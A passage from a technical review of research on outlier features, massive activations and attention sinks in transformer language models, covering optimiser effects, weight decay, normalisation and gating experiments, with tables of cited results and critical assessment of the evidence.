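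A further experiment placed fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks during training. When all blocks shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the residual stream's coordinates but appeared in the coordinates the blocks used for computation. When the rotation was different at every point where a block read or wrote, only small traces of the outliers remained. Both models performed about as well as the one without rotations, so models of this size do not need outliers aligned with particular coordinates.

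Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the standard optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the model's error would change if that weight changed. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and updates the weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

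where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Every weight has its own divisor, so the result depends on the coordinates in which the weights are expressed. A steady gradient of 0.0001 produces nearly the same step as a steady gradient of 1, because each is divided by its own typical size. The case against Adam was one of elimination, since Elhage and colleagues did not train a model with a different optimiser.

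The earlier study had ruled out the features of LayerNorm that favour particular coordinates, but it had not tested a model without normalisation. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested one. Its measure, kurtosis, is calculated after averaging each dimension over many inputs, so it mainly reflects persistent outlier dimensions. Removing the normalisation layers reduced the outliers, even with Adam's variant AdamW. Switching between types of normalisation did not help, and a version with no learned gains had the highest kurtosis of all. Optimisers that do not rescale each weight separately also greatly reduced the outliers.

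*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 follow-up by Caples and Neuhaus as further evidence against adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Park, Lee and colleagues replaced Adam with Muon, which works on a whole matrix of gradients at once. If the matrix has singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, Muon uses approximately $UV^{\top}$, which gives every direction in the matrix equal strength and does not scale individual weights separately.

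Changing the optimiser was not enough. The table shows excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) in models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the token embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon as above, with a single normalisation gain and an extra embedding projection | 0.04 |

A run that also used Muon for the embeddings still had an excess kurtosis of 361. Adam's scaling therefore contributes to outliers, but other parts of the model can sustain them without it. A model trained on a trillion tokens with all three changes stayed free of the usual outliers. In the shorter runs, the full method averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks at ordinary precision, compared with 41.5 for Adam.

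### How massive activations grow

EleutherAI released nine Pythia models with 154 checkpoints each, so researchers can follow their training from the first step to the last. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) recorded the largest activation in each layer and divided it by the median. They dropped the requirement that an activation exceed 100, because the smallest models have none that large. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion model and 3,200 in the 12-billion model.

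The ratio followed two patterns. In the first few and last few layers, it rose quickly, peaked and then fell. In the middle layers, it kept rising at a slowing rate until training ended. One formula with five adjustable parameters fits both:

$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\kappa x}\log x+K,\qquad x=\tau t+t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step. $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\kappa$ sets the rate of decay, and $K$ is the level the curve approaches in the long run. The other two parameters stretch and shift time. Across 188 layers, the formula explained an average of 98.4% of the variation in the ratio over training.

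The formula fits the curves closely, but five parameters can fit many smooth curves, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues leave the theoretical reason for the formula open. They also tried to predict the parameters from a model's architecture. Their best method explained 85% of the variation in $K$ but almost none in $\tau$, which largely determines when a peak occurs. The nine models have similar proportions, so the prediction of $K$ may not hold for other designs.

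The ratio can also be misleading, because it depends on the median as well as the largest activation. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained a model with 51 million parameters for 40,000 steps. In its fifth layer, the ratio climbed throughout training to about 400. The largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising because the median was falling faster. So a rising ratio in Pythia's middle layers does not show that the massive activation was still growing.

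### Which dimensions carry them

In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the three dimensions that were largest at the end of training had been the top three since about step 4,000 of 143,000. The 51-million-parameter model settled later relative to its shorter training run. Its largest activation moved from dimension 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000.

Which dimensions become outliers depends on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights.

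| Model | Seed | Three largest dimensions at the sink token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

No two Pythia runs share any of their top three outlier dimensions. Anyone clipping particular dimensions must therefore identify them again for each newly trained model, even if the architecture and data stay the same.

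Outlier dimensions keep changing in size after they settle early in training. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 in the default Pythia-410m run, the top three dimensions' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. The top three grew and then shrank slightly, while the middle-ranked dimensions shrank gradually and the fourth-ranked dimension shrank sharply. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large dimensions stayed large and others did not, since the measured forces on the two groups overlapped.

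They also argue that zeroing individual dimensions may fail because the sink will re-form on others, and say that the seed experiments confirm this. But those experiments show that a model retrained from scratch settles on different dimensions, not that a trained model moves its sink when someone zeroes a dimension. The weights are fixed during ordinary use, so the model could compensate only through dimensions that already support the sink. Pythia-410m had some of this redundancy at step 16,000. Zeroing one of its top three dimensions lowered the average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015, and zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08.

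### How a large activation damps the gradient

Normalisation removes the overall scale of a hidden state before the next block processes it, so a massive activation's size affects predictions only indirectly. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) propose in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that this size matters instead during training, when gradients pass backwards through the model.

Attention sends gradients back along the same routes it uses to move information forward. If token $t$ gives token $s$ an attention weight $a_{ts}$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the attention output for token $t$, the gradient at token $s$'s value vector $v_s$ is

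$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\delta_t$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error. Suppose 2,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token. Its value vector then receives half of each of their gradients. The differences between these gradients partly cancel, but whatever they have in common adds up. If their shared average is $\mu$ and the total attention that token $s$ receives is $M_s$, the expected squared size of the result is at least $M_s^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$.

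Chen, Lin and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink. They measured gradients at the normalised input to attention in models they trained and in four public models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

RMSNorm reduces this gradient before it reaches the residual stream. If a hidden state doubles in length, its normalised copy stays the same. A small change to the original then has half as much effect on the copy, so the gradient passing back through the normalisation step also halves. For a hidden state $x$, its normalised copy $\bar{x}$ and gains $g_i$, the theorem is

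$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rVert\le\frac{\max_i|g_i|}{\text{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_{\bar{x}}\mathcal{L}\rVert$$

This bound covers only the gradient that passes through the normalisation step, not the gradient that travels directly along the residual stream. A massive activation raises $\text{RMS}(x)$ at the sink token, where the incoming gradient is largest. If $\text{RMS}(x)$ is 41, as in the earlier LayerNorm and RMSNorm example, and the gains are near 1, the normalisation step passes back at most about a fortieth of the incoming gradient.

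To test whether gradient pressure causes massive activations, Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by $r/(r+C)$, where $r$ is the vector's squared length and $C$ is a learned scale. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale weakens their gradients most. In a 300-million-parameter model, it reduced the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to its neighbours' from about 40 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations were much smaller.

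V-scale also shrinks the value vectors, which could have suppressed the massive activations. Chen, Lin and Yao therefore trained a second version that changed only the gradients, not the forward calculation. This version also suppressed massive activations while keeping substantial attention sinks. The result is good evidence that gradients at the sink help produce massive activations, but the researchers ran this control only at 300 million parameters and do not rule out a role for the optimiser, the data or numerical precision.

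The theorem shows that a large hidden state would damp the gradient, but the theorem alone does not explain why such a state develops, because training reduces prediction error and does not directly reward small gradients. The theorem also gives a size sufficient to keep the gradient below a chosen level but no upper limit, so something else must stop the growth.

### Weight decay and peak size

McClendon and colleagues propose that weight decay stops activations from growing. In their clearest experiment, they resumed training the 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation size kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined on its usual schedule. Both conditions used the same batches in the same order, so weight decay caused the difference.

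That result is for the median across all dimensions. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate with weight decay it levelled off instead of falling. The experiment therefore does not show that weight decay makes a massive activation shrink after its peak.

The evidence on the largest activation comes from a separate set of runs with weight decay $\lambda$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the activation peak earlier and at a lower value. The peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so doubling the weight decay cuts it by about 29%. With no decay, the activation did not peak within the observed period.

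A simple model of the weights accounts for this relationship. Let $w$ be the weights that write to the dimension, and let $u$ be the change Adam would make to them before decay, per unit of learning rate. AdamW then updates them by

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(u-\lambda w)$$

The length of $w$ stops growing when the part of $u$ that points along $w$ equals $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$. If the activation's size $m$ is proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$ and Adam's push weakens as $c/m$, with $c$ a constant, the balance at the peak is

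$$\frac{c}{m}\propto\lambda m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\propto\lambda^{-1/2}$$

McClendon and colleagues chose the $1/m$ form because it matches the measured peaks, so the agreement with $\lambda^{-1/2}$ is not an independent test of that form. The form also implies that $\lVert w\rVert$ grows as the square root of time while decay is still weak, and their measurements before the peak show this pattern.

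The model does not explain why the activation declines after its peak. At a weight decay of 0.1, the activation shrank even though the length of $w$ rose from 10.8 to 11.5, and the study does not establish why.

Adam is central to this balance. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients sustaining the large dimensions were only about 0.0001 per unit of weight, compared with a weight decay of 0.01. After Adam rescaled the gradients, their effect on those dimensions exceeded that of the decay. This direct measurement supports the earlier suspicion of Adam, but it does not show that only Adam could keep the dimensions large.

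The evidence for the $\lambda^{-1/2}$ relationship comes from four settings in one very small model. According to the paper's figures, the model's largest activation peaked at about 45, well below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation.

The effect has a similar direction in a much larger model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed one training setting at a time in further runs of their 7-billion-parameter model. The sink ratio in the table measures how commonly attention heads favour the sink token.

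| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 billion tokens, weight decay 0.1) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate divided by four | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate multiplied by four | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| No decline in the learning rate | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| Longer memory for Adam's squared gradients | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
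| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation and made perplexity slightly worse. Doubling the training data halved the largest activation and gave the best perplexity in the table. Larger massive activations therefore don't indicate a better model, even though outliers spread as perplexity fell in the models Dettmers and colleagues compared.

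These runs also complicate the gradient account. Doubling the data strengthened the attention sinks but shrank the largest activation, while removing weight decay weakened the sinks and made the largest activation larger. If massive activations grew in proportion to the gradients gathering at sinks, stronger sinks should usually come with larger activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 of each text, the sink ratio dropped to 13.0% and the largest activation reached 38,470. The theorem allows these results, because it sets no upper limit and the sink ratio does not measure gradients directly, but the size of a massive activation is still a poor guide to how much gradient the model needs to damp.

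## How do massive activations produce attention sinks, and do sinks need them?

Massive activations make a token's normalised vector almost the same in every text, which gives later tokens a fixed target for their attention. Most sinks in standard pre-norm models form this way. Persistent and last-layer outlier dimensions are not part of this mechanism. But models trained with other forms of normalisation have sinks without activations in the thousands, and some training setups produce massive activations with hardly any sinks.

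### From two large values to a fixed key

An attention block reads a normalised copy of each hidden state. Take a token in LLaMA2-7B whose two massive activations have the average values 2,557 and −1,507, and suppose the other 4,094 entries are all about 0.2. The root mean square is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2{,}557^2+1{,}507^2+4{,}094\times0.2^2}{4{,}096}}\approx 46.4$$

Dividing by 46.4 turns the two large values into 55.1 and −32.5, and the others into about 0.004. By comparison, normalising an ordinary token with entries of 0.2 throughout would turn each entry into 1. The two large entries make up 99.998% of the first vector's squared length after normalisation, so that vector is sparse and retains almost nothing of what distinguished its token from others.

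The exact size of the massive activations matters little, as the table shows. In each row, the other entries start at 0.2.

| Two largest values before normalisation | The same two after | Other entries after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,557 and −1,507 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.004 |
| 256 and −151 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.04 |
| 25.6 and −15.1 | 50.6 and −29.8 | 0.4 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that once the normalised vector is sparse and nearly constant, further growth in the massive activation does little to strengthen a sink. This fits their run without weight decay, in which the largest activation tripled but sinks became less common.

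The ratio between the two values matters more, and it barely changes because one shared direction triggers both dimensions. In the LLaMA2-7B example with four massive activations, 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547, and 802 is 1.68 times 477. If each pair belongs to one token, normalisation turns the two tokens' hidden states into nearly the same vector, despite their very different sizes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that the hidden states of tokens with massive activations converge, pointing in varied directions before the step-up block and in almost identical directions after it.

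The attention block multiplies the normalised vector by its key matrix. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the parts of that matrix that read the two affected dimensions, the token's key is

$$k\approx 55.1\,w_1-32.5\,w_2$$

Both parts are fixed weights, so the key is nearly the same whatever the text. Each attention head in LLaMA2-7B uses 128-dimensional keys, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sink tokens' keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions of that space. Their derivation leaves out the position-dependent rotation that Llama models apply to queries and keys.

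### Why queries match that key

A fixed key attracts attention only if the queries of later tokens match it. The score is a dot product, so it depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle between them:

$$q\cdot k=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta$$

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured each factor of the attention score in Llama 3 8B. The first token had a much longer hidden state than other tokens but a shorter key, and its score was high because the angle between its key and the other tokens' queries was small. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens point closer to the sink's key than to one another's keys. In other heads, these queries match ordinary keys better, and attention follows the content of the text.

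Softmax then turns a moderate difference in scores into a large difference in attention. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. Suppose a sink has a score of 1 and each of 100 other tokens has a score of −5. The sink receives

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+100\,e^{-5}}\approx 80\%$$

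of the attention. With 1,000 other tokens at the same score, its share drops to 29%. Gu and colleagues observed a similar weakening in real models as texts got longer.

One measure of attention sinks is the share of attention heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3, though no principle determines the best threshold. By this measure, 92.5% of heads in LLaMA2-7B had a sink on natural text, and 90.1% did on random tokens. When the text was one token repeated, the figure fell to zero. Every token then has the same hidden state and the same massive activations, so the first token's key no longer stands out and attention spreads across all the tokens.

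### What the sink contributes

A token's value vector determines what it adds to the tokens that attend to it. A sink's value vector is nearly constant for the same reason as its key, and Gu and colleagues found that it is much shorter than those of other tokens. If a head gives 95% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and 5% to tokens whose value vectors have length 1, the head's output has a length of at most 0.145 and so has almost no effect on the residual stream.

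To see what remains, Sun and colleagues split the attention output for token $t$ into the part from the set of sink tokens $C$ and the part from all others:

$$\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}v_s=\sum_{s\in C}a_{ts}v_s+\sum_{s\notin C}a_{ts}v_s$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the first part was nearly identical for every later token in a sentence and very similar across sentences, so it works like a bias. A head can add such a bias and still have little effect, because the bias may be small.

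Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and copies that token's long value vector. Otherwise the head uses the start token as a sink. The start token's value vector is the shortest in the example, so the head then does almost nothing.

### Sinks in a trained model depend on massive activations

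In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether massive activations cause sinks in a trained model, Llama 3 8B. They removed the activations by discarding the first feed-forward block's output for the start token only. The start token's hidden state then stayed at most twice as long as those of the other tokens. In the layers that follow, the share of heads with a sink fell to zero, from a normal range of 85% to 100%.

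This intervention removes everything the block writes to the start token, including values of ordinary size. A second test in Pythia-410M clipped only the largest values. Sinks generally weakened as the clipping limit fell, although less predictably than the other quantities the researchers measured. The researchers also report that sinks persisted in some models after similar interventions, so they don't always depend on massive activations.

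*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an intervention that suppressed massive activations entirely but restored the sinks by removing the sink token's value vector, which complicates the claim that sinks need massive activations. One possible explanation is that a model avoids attending to a token that would add unwanted content. Massive activations would then matter partly because they keep the sink's value vector short and constant, and a model with another way to do that could form sinks without them.

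### Training models that have one without the other

Interventions on a finished model show what its existing weights rely on. Training new models shows whether a different design could produce sinks in another way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with three alternatives to the usual pre-norm design:

- **Sandwich normalisation** adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, before the block's output joins the residual stream.
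- **The query-key variant** of sandwich normalisation normalises only the queries and keys on the input side, instead of the block's whole input.
- **DynamicTanh** replaces RMSNorm with a bounded function that it applies to each number separately, so a large value in one dimension cannot shrink the others.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
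| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives cut the largest activation by at least 86% and predicted text at least as well as the baseline. Sinks stayed about as common with sandwich normalisation and became more common with DynamicTanh. Sinks therefore do not need values in the thousands. A value of 92 does not meet the definition of a massive activation, but it is unclear whether 520 and 153 do, because the paper gives no median activations for these models.

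The sandwich result follows from a limit on RMSNorm's output. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, RMSNorm cannot produce an entry larger than √4,096, or 64, before it applies the learned gain, so a block cannot write a value in the thousands in one step unless its gain is very large. DynamicTanh rules out the mechanism described above because it has no shared divisor that could turn two huge values into a sparse vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the DynamicTanh model still used the first token as a stable reference point, but they did not identify how.

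Gu and colleagues had reached a similar result in small models of about 60 million parameters. They moved normalisation from each block's input to the residual stream, an older design called post-norm. Sinks still appeared in 13.5% of heads, compared with 18.2% for pre-norm. Large values still appeared just before each normalisation step, but the step removed them from the hidden state passed to the next block.

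Massive activations can also occur with few sinks. The run described earlier that excluded early positions from the training loss had few sinks but a far larger peak activation than the baseline. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues restricted the loss further, to positions 2,048 to 4,096, the sink ratio was 1.2% and the largest activation was 7,193. Massive activations make a fixed key available, but the model may not learn queries that attend to it.

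The size of each attention head also affects whether queries can separate a sink's key from ordinary keys. With 32 heads, increasing the head dimension from 8 to 128 raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. This also increased total attention capacity, but the sink ratio still rose when total capacity was held constant, from 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 to 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256.

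### Building the bias into attention

If massive activations exist to supply a fixed key and value, a model that has these as ordinary parameters should not need to create them. Sun and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by giving each head a learned key $k'$ and value $v'$, which every token can attend to:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\,k']}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

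The model with an added key $k'$ in each attention head reached the same validation score as the standard model, but had no massive activations. Most attention went to the added key, even in the first layer. A third model had a learned sink token at the start of every text, and massive activations formed at that token. A sink token passes through the layers like any other token, so the model must still give it a distinctive hidden state to get a distinctive key. A separate $k'$ in each head makes that hidden state unnecessary.

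Three other additions did not remove the massive activations: a key and value fixed at zero, an extra learned feature in the queries and keys, and a constant added to the attention output. Gu and colleagues trained small models with different combinations of learned and fixed biases, and their results suggest why some of these additions failed.

| Addition to attention | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Massive activations |
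|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | Yes |
| Learned sink token | 74.1% | 0% | Yes, on the sink token |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | No |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | No |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | Yes |

All five models had a validation loss of 3.72 or 3.73. A learned key was enough to replace the first-token sink, even when its value contributed nothing. This suggests that the sink mattered in these models mainly because it absorbed spare attention, and less because it could add a constant.

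The added key still needed a value that contributed little to the attention output. When Gu and colleagues fixed that value at progressively larger sizes, the key attracted less attention. In the most extreme setting of one series, the share of heads with a sink on the added key fell from 73.3% to 1.5%, while the share with a sink on the first token rose from zero to 25.9%. Massive activations also returned as the fixed value grew.

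OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a simpler version of this idea. Each head has a learned sink logit that joins the other scores in the softmax but has no value vector, so attention that goes to it adds nothing to the head's output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found attention sinks at the first token in GPT-OSS's middle layers, along with massive activations. Their result supports Chen, Tian and colleagues, who measured a huge activation in gpt-oss-20b, over Qiu and colleagues, who found none.

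Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS still needs massive activations because a sink logit has no value vector and so cannot supply a bias. This is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that a learned key with a zero value vector was enough, although their models were far smaller. Another possible reason is that a sink logit gives every query in a head the same score, whereas a learned key gives each query a different score. The fixed zero key that failed in GPT-2 also gave every query the same score, zero.

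### Gates that let a head switch off

In gated attention, the model multiplies a head's output by a learned number or vector, called a gate. Setting the gate near zero gives the head another way to have no effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied what determined the gate's value.

| Gate depends on | Gate applies to | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
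| Current hidden state | Each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | Each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | All heads together | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | Each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Token's position | Not specified | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |

A gate removed most sinks only when it depended on the current hidden state and controlled each head separately. A constant gate can weaken a head for every token, but it cannot turn the head off for one token and on for the next. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models use sinks as a makeshift gate and stop doing so when they have a built-in one.

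*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports the same joint effect in Pythia-410M. With a gate after the attention step, sinks weakened and the largest activation across 16 blocks of text dropped from 17,536 to 378.

Gates do not always remove both massive activations and attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left average attention to the first token at 0.297. The gate's location may explain why the sink remained. A gate on a value vector can keep the sink token from affecting the head's output much without a massive activation, but it cannot turn off the whole head for a particular later token, so the head still needs a sink. The V-scale experiments described earlier, which also acted on value vectors, had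 the same outcome.

A small pilot in the same paper replaced the plain running sum in the residual stream with a learned combination of earlier layers' outputs. The average largest value dropped from 97.9 to 38.9, while attention to the sink rose from 0.183 to 0.202. Neither model reached the usual threshold for massive activations, so the pilot is only a rough guide to what happens in larger models.

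### What sinks may be for

The evidence from gates and learned keys favours the idea that sinks absorb attention when a head has no relevant token to attend to. Attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to place that weight somewhere harmless. Gu and colleagues tested the role of this constraint by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to one. In 1-billion-parameter models, the share of heads with a sink dropped from 45.1% to 2.5%, and no massive activations formed. Validation loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In their smaller models, forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to one brought the sinks back.

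Barbero and colleagues propose a broader purpose. Each attention step averages information from several tokens, and repeated averaging over many layers can make their hidden states too similar. They call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down. Their theorem limits how much a small change to token $i$'s starting vector can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes } i\to j}\bar a^{(L)}\cdots\bar a^{(1)}$$

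Here $v$ is a token's hidden state, $C$ limits how much one layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar a$ combines the heads' attention weights for one step of a route, adjusted for the residual connection. If 90% of each token's attention goes to a sink, at most 10% is left for other tokens at each step. Routes that pass between ordinary tokens three times then have at most a thousandth of the total weight they would have without the sink. The bound assumes fixed attention weights, but in a real model changing a token also changes the weights.

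Three of their experiments agree with the theory:

- Changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' hidden states in Gemma 7B much more when the start token was missing.
- In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the start token more than 80% of their attention was 46.0% with 8 billion parameters, 73.5% with 70 billion and 78.3% with 405 billion.
- In 120-million-parameter models trained on equal amounts of text, sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and more common with longer contexts.

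The Gemma test has an important weakness, because removing the start token can damage a model in other ways. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from a small model that had always seen one during training, the validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The greater spread of changes in Gemma may therefore be partly due to unfamiliar input. The trend with model size does not hold in every model family. Gu and colleagues studied five families and found more obvious sinks in larger models only in Pythia, though they used a lower attention threshold.

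Sun, Canziani and colleagues' results on text length are harder to reconcile with the over-mixing account. Sinks nearly disappeared when the training loss excluded early positions, but if sinks protect against mixing in long texts, training on long-range predictions should encourage them. When the loss included early positions, the maximum length made little difference, with a sink ratio of 42.1% for a maximum of 256 tokens and 46.0% for 4,096. These figures are compatible with the near absence of sinks at 128 tokens, since the effect of length may level off before 256, but they suggest that long contexts alone do not cause sinks.

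Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead connect sinks to short-range attention. They found that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, apart from the sink. By sending its remaining attention to the first token, such a head can use the last few words and ignore everything in between. In short texts, those few words are often enough to predict the next one, which may explain why the loss at early positions encourages sinks. This idea is compatible with idle heads, since in both cases a head limits what it reads from distant tokens.

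Within the over-mixing account, *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and other tokens. These separate roles would explain why biases, gates and normalisation can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks.

### Compression in the middle layers

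Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect massive activations to a further phenomenon called a compression valley. They stack the hidden states of all tokens in a text into a matrix, one row per token, and measure how evenly its singular values $\sigma_j$ share the total:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

This entropy $H$ is low when most of the matrix lies along a few directions. It drops sharply in the middle layers of many models. The researchers prove that a massive activation must cause such a drop. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ is the total for all other tokens, then

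$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with the first token. With the LLaMA2-7B values used above, $M$ is about 8.8 million. If 1,000 ordinary tokens have entries of 0.2 throughout, $R$ is about 164,000, so a single direction holds at least 98% of the total even when $\alpha$ is zero.

An experiment on Llama 3 8B confirmed the connection: removing the first feed-forward block's output at the start token kept entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, instead of letting it drop to 0.02. Across six models, changes in the start token's norm correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only at 0.58 with changes in the share of heads with sinks.

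Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information between tokens in their early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it near the end. To test this, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states. The probes were most accurate between about a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the models, while next-word predictions kept improving until the last layer.

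The theorem is weaker support for this proposal than it first appears. The low entropy comes mainly from one very large row in the matrix and would occur even if the other 1,000 tokens had completely different hidden states, so it does not show that the model has compressed the information in those tokens. Probe accuracy in the middle layers is correlated with massive activations, but the paper does not test whether it depends on them.

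### Are massive activations only an artefact?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the overlap between massive activations and sinks as a by-product of the pre-norm design, because a new model can be trained to suppress either one without making its predictions worse. But zeroing the massive activations in an already trained LLaMA2-7B makes its predictions collapse, because its other weights adapted to them during training.

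Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that they serve a real function. In a standard transformer, the residual stream is both a workspace and the place where the model stores its final answer. If massive activations were a side effect of combining these roles, separating them should remove the outliers. Vemula therefore trained models with two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$, while a protected stream $C$ only accumulates additions and supplies the final prediction:

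$$C_{\ell}=C_{\ell-1}+c_{\ell}\,P(D_{\ell})$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as an exact copy. The table shows results for models with 290 million parameters. The dimension ratio takes each dimension's average size over all tokens and divides the largest by the median. Start-token concentration compares the top dimension's size at the first token with its average over all tokens.

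| Model and stream | Dimension ratio | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, with a penalty on additions to the protected stream | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Two streams, scratch stream (no added penalty) | 17.8 | 2.63 |

An outlier formed in the protected stream, smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. Increasing the penalty on additions to that stream sixfold concentrated the outlier further. The 160-million-parameter version also developed an outlier there, with a ratio of 13 and a concentration of 3.04. Vemula concludes that models rebuild the outlier wherever their output is read from because they use it.

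The experiment is less direct than this conclusion suggests. The protected stream receives everything from the scratch stream, and its outlier was in the same dimension, 22, so the model may have copied the outlier rather than rebuilt it. Attention also reads mainly from the scratch stream, where a massive activation could still support a sink. The measurements do not clearly identify massive activations either. They use a ratio of averages over all tokens, which is better suited to detecting persistent outlier dimensions. The standard model's concentration of 1.01 means its top dimension was about as large at the first token as elsewhere.

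The model with normalised queries and keys is also evidence against the claim that the outlier is necessary. It had almost no concentration on the first token, yet all four models had similar perplexities, between 55.4 and 57.7. Vemula trained each configuration only once, but the result does show that a separate output stream is not enough to prevent an outlier at the first token. Changing how attention forms its queries and keys did prevent one in the same experiment.

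## How do outlier dimensions rescale the other dimensions?

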